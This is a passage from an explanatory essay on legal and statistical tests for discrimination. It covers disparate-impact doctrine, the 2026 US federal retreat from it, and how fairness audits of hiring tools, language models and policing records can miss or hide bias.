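where E means the average. Among people with the same legitimate characteristics, in other words, the model's average error should not depend on the group.

Suppose that 90% of older borrowers and 80% of younger ones with similar incomes would repay. A model that estimates those rates produces a disparity but makes no error. If it instead estimates 70% for younger borrowers, it underrates them by 10 percentage points, and the lender could be liable for that error. Forcing the two estimates to be equal could harm the younger borrowers it was meant to help, for instance by giving them loans they cannot repay.

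The distinction is useful for legal reasoning but hard to turn into a test. Nobody observes a borrower's true probability of repaying, so a lender can only estimate the error, perhaps from the same biased records that produced it. Sargeant and Magnusson accept that this makes their condition hard to assess.

### Putting the context into the metric

In *AI Fairness Compliance* (2025), Calegari tries to automate more of the work. An auditor starts with an existing metric and works with legal and other experts to choose contextual variables, such as a school's region or funding. The auditor then calculates the metric separately for each value of a variable, averages the results and compares the protected groups. Calegari tried the method on models that predict students' academic performance, with data and advice from the agency that assesses education in the Canary Islands. Schools might use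 such predictions to identify likely dropouts, and a mistaken prediction could stigmatise a student.

These models produce a score, so the size of the disparity depends on the cut-off. Calegari calculates conditional demographic disparity at many cut-offs and reports the proportion at which it stays within a chosen tolerance for every group. The tolerance has a large effect on the result, though she leaves it to judicial experts and treats its value as unimportant for her purposes. A model with a disparity of 4 percentage points at every cut-off counts as fair at all of them under a tolerance of 5 points and at none under a tolerance of 3. The method improves on a bare ratio by requiring an auditor to state which circumstances count, but somebody still has to set a threshold.

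### What developers can test before deployment

A court usually examines a hiring tool after an employer has used it. By then nobody can learn how the rejected applicants would have performed. A developer has better information, because the records used to build a tool already contain outcomes, such as whether each past employee stayed for two years. Raghavan and Kim want auditors to use these outcomes before an employer deploys the tool.

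They would keep the comparison of selection rates and add three measures. Predictive validity is how accurately the tool predicts the outcome at the cut-off the employer intends to use. Differential validity is the difference in that accuracy between groups. Subgroup calibration is whether people with the same score are about equally likely to have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. If 70% of the people in group A with a particular score stay for two years, about 70% of those in group B with that score should stay too.

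Each measure can reveal problems that others miss. A tool that selects people at random will tend to pass a comparison of selection rates, but it has no predictive validity. A tool that learned from supervisors' biased ratings may appear accurate and well calibrated when tested against those ratings, but a comparison of selection rates does not use them and can still show a disparity. Finding a disparity also gives the developer a reason to look for a better model. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that models with similar accuracy can produce quite different disparities.

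The developer's advantage over a court may be smaller than it seems. An employer has already selected its past employees, so they may differ from future applicants. Raghavan and Kim acknowledge that a model might pass a parity test in New York City and fail it in Atlanta. A firm could also improve its results by adding well-qualified people from one group to the test data. Raghavan and Kim therefore want firms to document and disclose the choices they made in an audit, and they would not let a passing result protect a firm from later claims. That protection would give firms a reason to manipulate the audit.

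### Delay, cost and unequal resources

*Seymour-Smith* also supports the main objection to contextual judgment, that it is slow, expensive and unpredictable. The two women lost their jobs in May 1991, and the House of Lords ruled in February 2000. An employer reading the same figures could not have predicted which judges would find them sufficient, and few rejected job applicants could pay for such a case. A company with good lawyers can dispute the comparison group, the region, the period and the attributes to hold constant, and winning one of these arguments may be enough to defeat the claim.

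Wachter and colleagues warn that flexibility can become "runaway subjectivity", which would let companies that want to discriminate choose whichever metric suits them. Claimants often cannot afford reliable statistical work, and the EU court has ruled that employers need not release other employees' personal data to help them. People may not even know they have a claim, because an applicant whom a tool filters out sees only a rejection.

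Supporters of judging disparities in context propose standardising the evidence while leaving courts to decide each case. If operators all reported conditional demographic disparity in the same way, both sides would start from the same figures, and claimants would not have to pay for their own. Regular testing could also uncover disparities that no applicant would notice. If a company withholds relevant information, a court can respond by requiring it to prove that it did not discriminate.

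Those who favor judging disparities in context can add that fixed thresholds give powerful companies a way to argue against claims of discrimination. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who remove the data that contribute to a large difference in selection rates and rebuild the model until it meets the threshold.

These replies deal with the cost of evidence better than with unpredictability. The warehouse company would know its disparity exactly and still not know whether a judge would find it too large. It would also calculate the figures itself, and could make a real problem disappear from them by conditioning on employment gaps. Wachter and colleagues concede that, without regulation, only the operators of these systems are likely to have the data and expertise to produce the statistics. A claimant can challenge an operator's choices in court, but someone who never learns that a tool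 rejected her depends on a regulator to challenge them.

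## Whether unequal effects alone can be discrimination

Several American regulators have stopped challenging practices for their unequal effects unless they suspect intentional discrimination. President Trump ordered the change in April 2025, and on 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave a constitutional argument for it.

The two sides disagree about what a claimant must show beyond a raw disparity, which neither claims is enough to prove discrimination. One side holds that a practice is discriminatory if it causes a disparity and the employer cannot justify it, whatever the employer intended. The other holds that the law forbids only intentional discrimination, so a disparity matters only as evidence of intent.

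### Liability without intent

In *Griggs*, a unanimous Supreme Court described Duke Power's diploma and test requirements as "built-in headwinds" and held that Congress was concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Many Black workers had gone to segregated and inferior schools, and the diploma requirement extended the effects of that schooling to jobs at the company's power station.

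An applicant loses the job whether the employer was malicious or careless, and an employer loses little by dropping a requirement that doesn't help it choose employees. If the requirement does help, the employer can keep it. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds. It may exclude more women than men, but a furniture remover could probably justify it, while an insurance office could not.

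The Civil Rights Act of 1991 codified this rule without mentioning motive. Pauline Kim (Raghavan's co-author on the four-fifths rule) and Olatunde Johnson rely on that text in an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that Congress had the power to prohibit disparate impact and did so expressly, and that the prohibition does not require an employer's workforce to match any racial proportion.

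In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court went further in one respect, holding that claimants need not show why their group did worse. The Home Office required officials who wanted promotion to certain grades to pass a general skills test. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at about 37% of the rate of younger ones. These gaps were very unlikely to be due to chance, but nobody knew what about the test produced them. The Court of Appeal had required the claimants to explain the gaps, but the Supreme Court disagreed because the legislation had never demanded an explanation. Lady Hale added that the reason for a group's disadvantage need not be unlawful in itself or under the employer's control.

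The claimants in *Essop* had not yet won, because each still had to show that they had suffered the group's disadvantage. The Home Office could reply that a particular candidate had failed for another reason, such as arriving late. It could also try to justify the test. Lady Hale thought employers should not be ashamed of having to justify a practice, since many practices with unequal effects exist for good reasons.

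Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that automated screening makes disparate-impact law more important. She notes that software can reject qualified people for reasons that not even the employer can adequately explain. A claimant who has to prove a motive may find none, because the employer bought the tool in good faith and the tool learned its scoring from old records. Under disparate-impact law, the question is instead whether the tool measures what the job requires.

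Burrows gives an example from outside software, in which a trucking company tested applicants without evidence that the test related to driving. Many of the women who failed it had already done the work successfully, and in 2021 the EEOC used disparate-impact law to obtain relief for them. Burrows also values the law because it gives developers a reason to check that their tools predict performance. That incentive is incomplete, since a useless tool that rejects every group at the same rate gives nobody a disparate-impact claim.

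### Effects as evidence of intent

The Office of Legal Counsel starts from a different idea of equality, in which each person is entitled to the same treatment under the law but no group is entitled to a particular result. Title VII forbids employers to reject someone "because of" race, which the Office takes to mean that the employer would have decided differently but for the person's race. It reads the Constitution the same way. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law is not invalid simply because it affects a greater proportion of one race than of another.

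The Office then argues that liability for effects undermines equal treatment. Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so nearly every employer is at risk. Defending a requirement is expensive, and the surest way to avoid it is to look at the racial results and change decisions until the disparity disappears. Some people then lose jobs because of their race. The government may not discriminate this way itself, so the Office concludes that it may not pressure employers to do so.

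The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group. She reported that she had not had to pay. The commission argues that if almost everything has a disparate impact, an agency can choose whom to accuse, and it fears that the agency will choose on political grounds.

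The FTC also denies that intent is too hard to prove. Judges have decades of experience in seeing through neutral excuses, and they can infer a motive from circumstances. A disparity may also originate outside the institution where it appears, so presuming the institution guilty is unfair. The unfairness matters more because people hear a finding of discrimination as an accusation of racism. Lady Hale answers that nobody should attach stigma to the duty to justify. That may be correct in law without changing how the public hears the word "discrimination".

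The FTC also objects to how investigators sometimes estimate customers' race from surnames and addresses when a company has no record of it. Critics say this method has high error rates for minorities. That is a good reason to be cautious about the resulting statistics, but the same caution applies when a claimant offers them as evidence of intent.

### The three corrections

The Office of Legal Counsel would let statistics support a claim of intentional discrimination, and it would keep disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent, in Justice Scalia's phrase. It proposes three corrections to confine the doctrine to that purpose, each of which rules out an innocent explanation for what the employer did.

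The first proposed change would make business necessity easier to prove. An employer would have to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, because an employer with a sensible reason for a rule probably adopted it for that reason. Background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores would count as job related unless the claimant could show otherwise.

The second requires "robust causality". From the start of the case, the claimant would have to identify a specific practice and allege facts showing that it caused the disparity. If the practice did not cause the disparity, the employer's motives cannot explain it.

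The third concerns less discriminatory alternatives. The claimant would have to prove that the alternative matches the employer's practice in both cost and effectiveness. An employer would lose nothing by adopting such an alternative, so refusing it looks suspicious. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer should win.

If an applicant from group B challenged the warehouse company's tool for rejecting her over a gap in her employment history, the company would reply that people with steady histories are more reliable. Under the first correction, that reply would probably be enough even without supporting records. She would have to plead how the deduction for gaps affected each group, perhaps before she had seen how the tool worked. If she proposed a practical test as an alternative, the company could point out that it costs more than scanning a form.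 Her chances would be much better if the tool had marked people down for something with no apparent link to the job, such as the typeface of their CVs.

The first correction can miss intentional discrimination, because an employer that wants to exclude a group can choose a requirement with some plausible use, and a court that accepts any plausible use will allow it. The Office's list of presumptively job-related practices includes high-school graduation, one of the requirements the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. These facts make the outcome of *Griggs* compatible with the Office's view, but the justices did not rely on them, because they treated intent as irrelevant.

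The corrections are also hard to reconcile with the statute. The employer must "demonstrate" that a practice is job related, which under Title VII includes meeting the burden of persuasion. A presumption in the employer's favour would partly restore the *Wards Cove* rule that Congress reversed in 1991. Congress also told courts to apply the law on alternative practices as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision. The Office nevertheless cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must match the original in cost. The Court took that language from a 1988 opinion, though only four justices had joined the relevant part.

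The Office's general answer to such objections is that when a reading of a statute raises serious constitutional doubts, lawyers should choose another reading if one is fairly possible. Its model is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that a section of the Voting Rights Act aimed at discriminatory results applies only where there is a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes the Office's opinion as a call for the Court to "update" *Griggs* in the same way.

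Burrows replies that *Callais* involved the deliberate use of race to draw an electoral district, which has little in common with a neutral employment law. The parallel is closer than Burrows suggests, because the Court also reinterpreted a provision about results. But the Office describes the voting provision's terms as vague, whereas Title VII sets out who must prove what at each step and so leaves less room for a narrower reading.

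### Two causal questions

Both sides talk about causation, but they often mean different things by it. One question is whether a practice caused the disparity between groups, and the other is whether a person's group membership caused the decision about that person.

Suppose that without the deduction for employment gaps, the warehouse tool would have selected 204 of the 400 applicants from group A and 98 of the 200 from group B. The selection rates would then be 51% and 49%, compared with the actual 50% and 38%, so the deduction caused 10 of the 12 percentage points of disparity. But someone from group A with the same employment history as the rejected applicant from group B would have received the same deduction and also been rejected. Her group membership therefore did not cause the decision, at least if the comparison holds her history fixed.

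Group membership can also cause a decision while having almost no effect on the selection rate. If an interviewer turns down one applicant because she belongs to group B, that one rejection among 200 applicants barely changes the rate.

Lady Hale explicitly distinguished direct discrimination, which needs a causal link between the characteristic and the treatment, from indirect discrimination, which needs one between the practice and the disadvantage. Of these two links, *Griggs* and *Essop* require only the second. In the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, "because of" concerns the person's membership in a protected group, while "robust causality" concerns the practice. A strict robust causality requirement is therefore compatible with liability for unintended effects. The Office differs from its critics in also requiring an inference from an unjustified practice to a likely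 motive.

*Wards Cove* shows why courts insist on knowing whether a practice produced a disparity. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most cannery workers were nonwhite and most workers in other jobs were white. The appeals court treated this contrast as a prima facie case. The Supreme Court reversed because the contrast did not show whether any hiring practice had produced it. For example, few of the people qualified for the other jobs might have been nonwhite. Congress left this part of the ruling in place in 1991.

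A harder disagreement concerns disparities that begin outside the company. The Office wants claimants to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, "not external factors or other employer practices". If this excludes only the disparity that would exist without the practice, the warehouse company is answerable for 10 points but not for the remaining 2. But someone could argue that the employment gaps have external causes, such as illness or caring for relatives, and that the company therefore caused none of the disparity. This argument would defeat almost every claim, since a neutral rule can disadvantage a group only if the group already differs in some way. In *Griggs*, for example, Duke Power had not created the segregated schools. *Essop* rejects the argument for British law, and American courts would have to reject it too to keep anything like *Griggs*.

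### Whether liability leads to decisions by race

The constitutional argument depends heavily on how employers respond to the threat of lawsuits. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court predicted that employers who had to defend every imbalance would resort to racial quotas. It repeated the worry in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case that both sides cite. The Court accepted there that people could sue under the Fair Housing Act without proving intent, but it warned of "serious constitutional questions" if a statistical disparity alone were enough for liability and asked lower courts to apply safeguards.

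The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, had given firefighters a promotion exam, and Black and Hispanic candidates passed at roughly half the rate of white candidates, far below four-fifths. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled in their favour. It held that an employer may discard results for this reason only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable, and that the pass rates alone were not enough because the city might well have been able to justify the exam.

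In *Ricci*, New Haven did discard test results because of race, out of fear of liability, but the Court held that decision unlawful. A competent lawyer would now tell an employer that discarding results is legally risky and that a test it can defend is better protection. Title VII also bans separate cut-off scores, one of the crudest ways to balance a workforce. The Office replies that New Haven's decision shows how strong the pressure is, because the city was unlikely to be liable and discarded the results anyway.

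One city's conduct cannot show how common such decisions are. Kim and Johnson say the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and Burrows makes the same criticism. They are largely right, because the opinion relies on the incentive the doctrine creates, on judges' predictions and on *Ricci*, and contains no data on what employers do. But developers do rebuild hiring models to satisfy the four-fifths rule, which gives the Office's argument some support by showing that the prospect of liability affects which tools companies choose.

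A separate question is whether rebuilding a model is racial discrimination. If the warehouse company deletes a useless variable, it still scores every applicant by the same rules. But the Office maintains that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That position is hard to reconcile with the Office's third correction, which would hold an employer liable for refusing an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity. An employer that adopts such a practice to shrink the disparity seems to have the forbidden purpose. The opinion doesn't explain how an employer should avoid both risks.

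### The federal retreat

Executive Order 14281, which Trump signed on 23 April 2025, told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department says the June 2026 opinion helps carry out the order. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026), the EEOC dropped its pending disparate-impact cases within about a month of the order. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the agency told its offices to close every investigation based only on disparate impact by the end of the month. People who had complained received letters allowing them to sue on their own, and one of them sued the EEOC for abandoning her case. The agency also cut the jobs of many of the statisticians and economists who had worked on such claims.

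The retreat has continued since the opinion. In October 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records. In July it had proposed to stop collecting the annual workforce reports that large private employers have filed since 1966. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, report that the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, thinks the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. The agency has used them to set priorities and guide investigations. Losing them would also make intentional discrimination harder to find, because even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as evidence of a pattern of it.

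Other agencies have also changed their policies on credit and education. Three days after its opinion on employment, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made a similar change to its credit rules, effective in July, although Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) warns lenders that they can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The FTC abandoned disparate impact enforcement on 7 August, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). The Education Department will no longer treat a school policy as discriminatory because of its effects alone. According to Ma's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), officials had applied the old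 standard most prominently to school discipline, because schools are more likely to suspend or expel Black students.

### What the opinion leaves in place

None of this repealed Title VII. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) notes that neither an agency nor the president can undo a law passed by Congress. *Griggs* and the later Supreme Court decisions also stand. Lawyers disagree about which agencies the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green describes it as binding only the EEOC, whereas National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding all federal agencies. Courts do not have to follow it under either reading.

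Employers still face disparate-impact lawsuits from workers and claims from state agencies. New York and New Jersey expanded their disparate-impact rules in December 2025, and Illinois and Maryland passed bills to put the doctrine into their statutes. Former EEOC leaders, including Burrows, have warned that the opinion "risks misleading employers", according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

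Advisers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) tell companies to keep measuring disparities, partly because a lawsuit over a decision made now may reach court under another president. But labour economists also said fewer new clients had been asking for broad audits in recent years. Workers can sue only over disparities that somebody has noticed, so a decline in auditing could weaken the law even if its text stayed the same.

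The Supreme Court may soon say more about how effects and intent are related. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a claim that a neutral school-admissions policy in Montgomery County, Maryland, is racially discriminatory. Appeals courts have disagreed about such cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week Feb. 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026). Some require proof that the policy harmed a racial group as a whole, and others accept proof of harm to an individual student. The justices will decide whether the challengers must show that the targeted group received fewer places overall than its share of applicants would predict. If the challengers don't have to show this, a policy could count as intentional discrimination against a group that received its proportionate share of places. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the ruling could affect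 employment law.

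## Whether a small disparity rules out discrimination

In the Montgomery County case, a policy may discriminate against a group even though the group receives its proportionate share of places. A hiring tool that passes a fairness test may also discriminate. In the invented example of 1,000 hiring tools, 750 pass by scoring 0.8 or more, and 30 of those discriminate. Passing therefore lowers the probability that a tool discriminates from 10% to 4%.

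A small disparity would be reassuring if tools that discriminate rarely passed fairness tests. How often they pass depends on how much data the tester has, how the tester combines the data, who is included in the records, how closely the test resembles the tool's real use, and whether the developer built the tool to pass.

### Too few decisions to tell

Suppose a company hires 30 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women. The gap is 2 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 0.93, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The gap is also not statistically significant, because chance alone would usually produce one at least this large.

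The company could truthfully report that it found no significant difference between men and women. Many readers would take this to mean that there was no difference, which the data do not show. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true gaps that are reasonably compatible with the data. The usual approximation is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hiring rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants. Here it is 2 points plus or minus nearly 13, or from about −11 to +15. The company's process might favour women by 11 points or men by 15. The same data are compatible with a true impact ratio as low as 0.60.

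Suppose the process really gave men a 30% chance of being selected and women a 20% chance. With 100 applicants of each sex, a significance test would detect this difference less than 40% of the time. About one time in ten, the women's selection rate would be within 2 points of the men's or higher than it. Raghavan and Kim note that a data set can be too small to reveal discrimination that exists, and that firms facing a significance test may choose smaller data sets for that reason.

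In a significance test, the analyst assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong. This makes sense when someone is accusing the company, because an accuser ought to have evidence. It makes much less sense when the company is declaring its own process fair, because the less data the company collects, the harder its claim is to refute.

An equivalence test reverses the assumption. Before seeing the results, the tester sets an equivalence margin, the largest tolerable gap. The test then assumes that the true gap is at least that large, in one direction or the other, and the company has to produce enough data to rule out both possibilities. With the conventional 5% risk of error on each side, the company passes if a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. The table applies a 5-point margin to three companies.

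| Men hired | Women hired | 90% interval for the gap (points) | Significant difference? | Parity within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 28 of 100 | −8.6 to +12.6 | No | Not shown |
| 450 of 1,500 | 420 of 1,500 | −0.7 to +4.7 | No | Shown |
| 450 of 1,500 | 330 of 1,500 | +5.4 to +10.6 | Yes | Ruled out |

The first two companies have identical hiring rates, and neither has a significant difference. Only the second has grounds for claiming parity.

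At these hiring rates, a company would need more than 1,200 applicants of each sex to show parity within 5 points, so most small firms would fail an equivalence test however fairly they treated people. Failing is therefore not evidence of discrimination, and often means only that there were too few applicants to tell. The result also depends on the margin, since the first company would pass with a margin of 15 points.

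### Gaps that cancel in the total

More data would not help if the tester adds up the wrong things. Imagine a firm that hires 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for one job, and 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for another. In total it hires 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, which is perfect parity. Yet for each job one sex has half the other's chance, and luck would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 times. A million applicants divided in the same way would give an even more precise estimate of zero. (Causal routes within a single decision can cancel too.)

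The Supreme Court considered a related problem in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A state agency required employees who wanted to become supervisors to pass a written test. About 54% of the 48 Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates, for an impact ratio of 0.68. The agency then chose among those who had passed, promoting 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white ones. Four Black employees who had failed the test sued. The state replied that the "bottom line" favoured Black candidates.

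The Court rejected this defence by five votes to four. The majority held that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, so an employer cannot make up for an unjustified barrier by treating other members of the group well. The dissenters thought a disparate-impact claim is about a group and that the group's overall result should decide it. An employee who fails an irrelevant test gains nothing from a colleague's promotion, though the dissenters were right that only group figures could show the test's adverse impact. The 1978 Guidelines had been closer to the dissenters' view, because the agencies usually did not expect an employer to examine each step of a process if the whole showed no adverse impact.

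Pooling matters even more for software vendors, whose data may cover hundreds of employers. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on the game results of current employees, and the model either recommends an applicant or doesn't. An employer is unlikely to consider an applicant the model doesn't recommend.

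Among applicants who reported their race, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.90. Every group's ratio was above 0.8, as researchers from pymetrics had found earlier. Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratios for each position. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82, or 10.6%, had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. These positions attracted about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications would have been recommended.

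Grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of these disparities. A group's combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York City's example of how to audit a vendor's tool appears to merge data from several employers, so an auditor who followed it could miss the same disparities.

Dividing the data can also mislead, because an auditor who checks hundreds of positions will find some significant gaps by luck. Bommasani and colleagues at first counted 136 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, but the number fell to 82 after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms. They may also have missed some, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race and many positions had too few people to test. They could not measure applicants' ability or the models' accuracy, so they cannot tell how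 many of the 82 disparities an employer could justify.

Experiments with fictitious applicants avoid that last difficulty because the researchers control the qualifications. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and assigned the names at random. Employers contacted about 25% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23% of those with distinctively Black names, a ratio of about 0.92, which would pass the four-fifths rule. But the racial gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, even though some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

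Gaps can also run in opposite directions for different outcomes. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested tended to rate women as more qualified and more hirable than men but recommend lower pay for them. An auditor who looked only at hiring would miss the disadvantage in pay.

### Discrimination before the records begin

A fairness test can include only the people in the records. If discrimination affects who gets recorded, the records may show equal treatment even when people were treated unequally. This is a familiar problem in research on policing, because police usually record the people they stop but not the people they see and leave alone.

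Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pedestrians who behave in the same ways, with 100 in each group acting threateningly. The officers stop everyone who acts threateningly and also stop 100 Black pedestrians who are doing nothing wrong.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians seen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Threatening and stopped | 100 | 100 |
| Force used against them | 20 | 30 |
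| Harmless and stopped | 0 | 100 |
| Force used against them | 0 | 10 |
| Rate of force among people stopped | 20% | 20% |
| Uses of force per 1,000 people seen | 20 | 40 |

The police records show that officers use force in 20% of stops for each race. Yet they use force against twice as many Black pedestrians as white pedestrians, and they are harsher even towards Black pedestrians who behave like the white pedestrians they stop. Officers also stop harmless Black pedestrians, which lowers the rate of force for Black pedestrians overall and hides both kinds of discrimination.

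In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) analysed this problem using New York City's records of pedestrian stops from 2003 to 2013. The economist Roland Fryer had used the same records to study police use of force, controlling for many details of each encounter. Knox and colleagues argue that such controls often cannot remove the error, because the records omit the people whom officers chose not to stop. They estimate that 39% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were discriminatory, compared with 10% if bias in stopping is ignored. In a blog post of the same title, they estimate that officers laid hands on a Black or Hispanic civilian 307,000 times when they would not have done so to a white one, compared with roughly 75,000 if that bias is ignored.

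These corrected numbers depend on the share of stops of Black and Hispanic civilians that officers would not have made if the civilians had been white. The records do not contain this share, so Knox and colleagues took values of 32% for Black and 35% for Hispanic civilians from a separate analysis. In a *Corrigendum* (2026), they explained that a coding error had applied 35% to both groups, and that correcting it changes the results only slightly. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) uses a different method, which needs outside data too, and also finds that ignoring selection can severely understate the risk of force for minorities.

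Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, think the problem is less general than this suggests. They consider a prosecutor who reads the file on each arrested person and decides whether to bring charges. The arrests may have been discriminatory, but they happened before the prosecutor saw the files. A researcher can therefore ask more narrowly whether this prosecutor would have treated the same file differently if it had described a person of another race.

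Let C be 1 if the prosecutor brings charges, R the race stated in the file, and X everything else in it. Among arrested people, the average effect of race on charging is

Σₓ [P(C = 1 | R = Black, X = x) − P(C = 1 | R = white, X = x)] × P(X = x).

In words, the researcher compares charging rates for Black and white people with matching files, then averages the differences across all kinds of file. This works if X includes everything that influenced the prosecutor and differs by race, a condition Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. The method also requires files of each kind for both Black and white people. If prosecutors saw witness statements that the researcher did not, and such statements were more common in white people's cases, the estimate could be wrong.

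Even a correct estimate of zero would show only that the prosecutor did not discriminate. If officers wrote harsher reports about Black suspects, a prosecutor who treated equal files equally would still pass on the officers' bias. Gaebler and colleagues say they aim to measure discrimination in one decision, not the discrimination that accumulates over several. They also concede that police use of force is a hard case for their method, because the same officer usually decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and it is difficult to imagine the person's perceived race changing between the two decisions.

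Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, replied that prominent studies continue to apply standard methods to contaminated records. According to *bias both ways*, a commentary on the dispute, they dismiss subset ignorability as a "knife edge". The commentary instead describes it as a border between errors in opposite directions, so an analyst could overestimate one type of discrimination while underestimating another. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) continues the research on the New York data and examines how race affects force in all the encounters that could have led to a stop, most of which left no record. Neither side's argument justifies inferring from equal rates of force among stopped people that officers treat the races alike.

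If a company's recruiters encourage any promising man to apply but encourage only outstanding women, the women who apply will be stronger on average. A hiring tool that selects men and women from this pool at equal rates probably treats women worse than equally able men.

Gaebler and colleagues' condition should be easier to meet for software than for a prosecutor, because an auditor may be able to obtain every input the software used. But comparing people with identical inputs reveals only direct discrimination, so it would miss an unjustified deduction for employment gaps.

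### Tests that differ from real use

Raghavan and Kim warn that when a hiring tool scores applicants, its developer can choose a cut-off at which the groups pass at similar rates even though the ranking strongly favours one of them. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the cut-off, but 16 of the top 20 are men. The impact ratio at the cut-off is 1. If a recruiter interviews only the top 20, the ratio is 4/16, or 0.25. Even if the recruiter interviews everyone who passed, a high score can still influence later decisions.

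Another kind of test changes an applicant's characteristics and measures the effect on the ranking. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) describe one such test, developed mainly by staff of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. A language model writes a neutral CV and nine variants, each adding a signal of a characteristic such as sex, age or disability and meant to leave the qualifications unchanged. A program ranks the CVs by how closely they match a job description. In a worked example with five jobs and 100 invented candidates, all nine variants had an impact ratio between 0.84 and 0.92, so they passed a threshold of 0.8. Yet candidates moved by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places in a ranking of 100.

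Yashwant and colleagues use a different ratio from the one in the Guidelines. They calculate the share of candidates in the original top ten who are still there after the change. A ratio of 0.84 means about one in six lost their place, though their qualifications were supposed to be unchanged. The four-fifths rule allows some difference between groups partly because real groups of applicants differ. That reason doesn't apply when the candidates are the same people, so 0.8 looks much too lenient here.

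However, the movement in the rankings is weak evidence of discrimination. Candidates moved up as well as down, and the average match score rose slightly for every variant. The study also compares the neutral CV only with itself, so it can't show how far an irrelevant change of wording would have moved the same candidates. Yashwant and colleagues present the results as an illustration from a single run, not as findings about any system in use.

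*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides stronger evidence that an overly simple test can miss bias. Karvonen and Marks asked large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether a company should interview a candidate. They told the models not to discriminate and varied the names on otherwise identical CVs to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. When the instructions were short and generic, the gaps in interview rates between these groups were close to zero, as in earlier studies.

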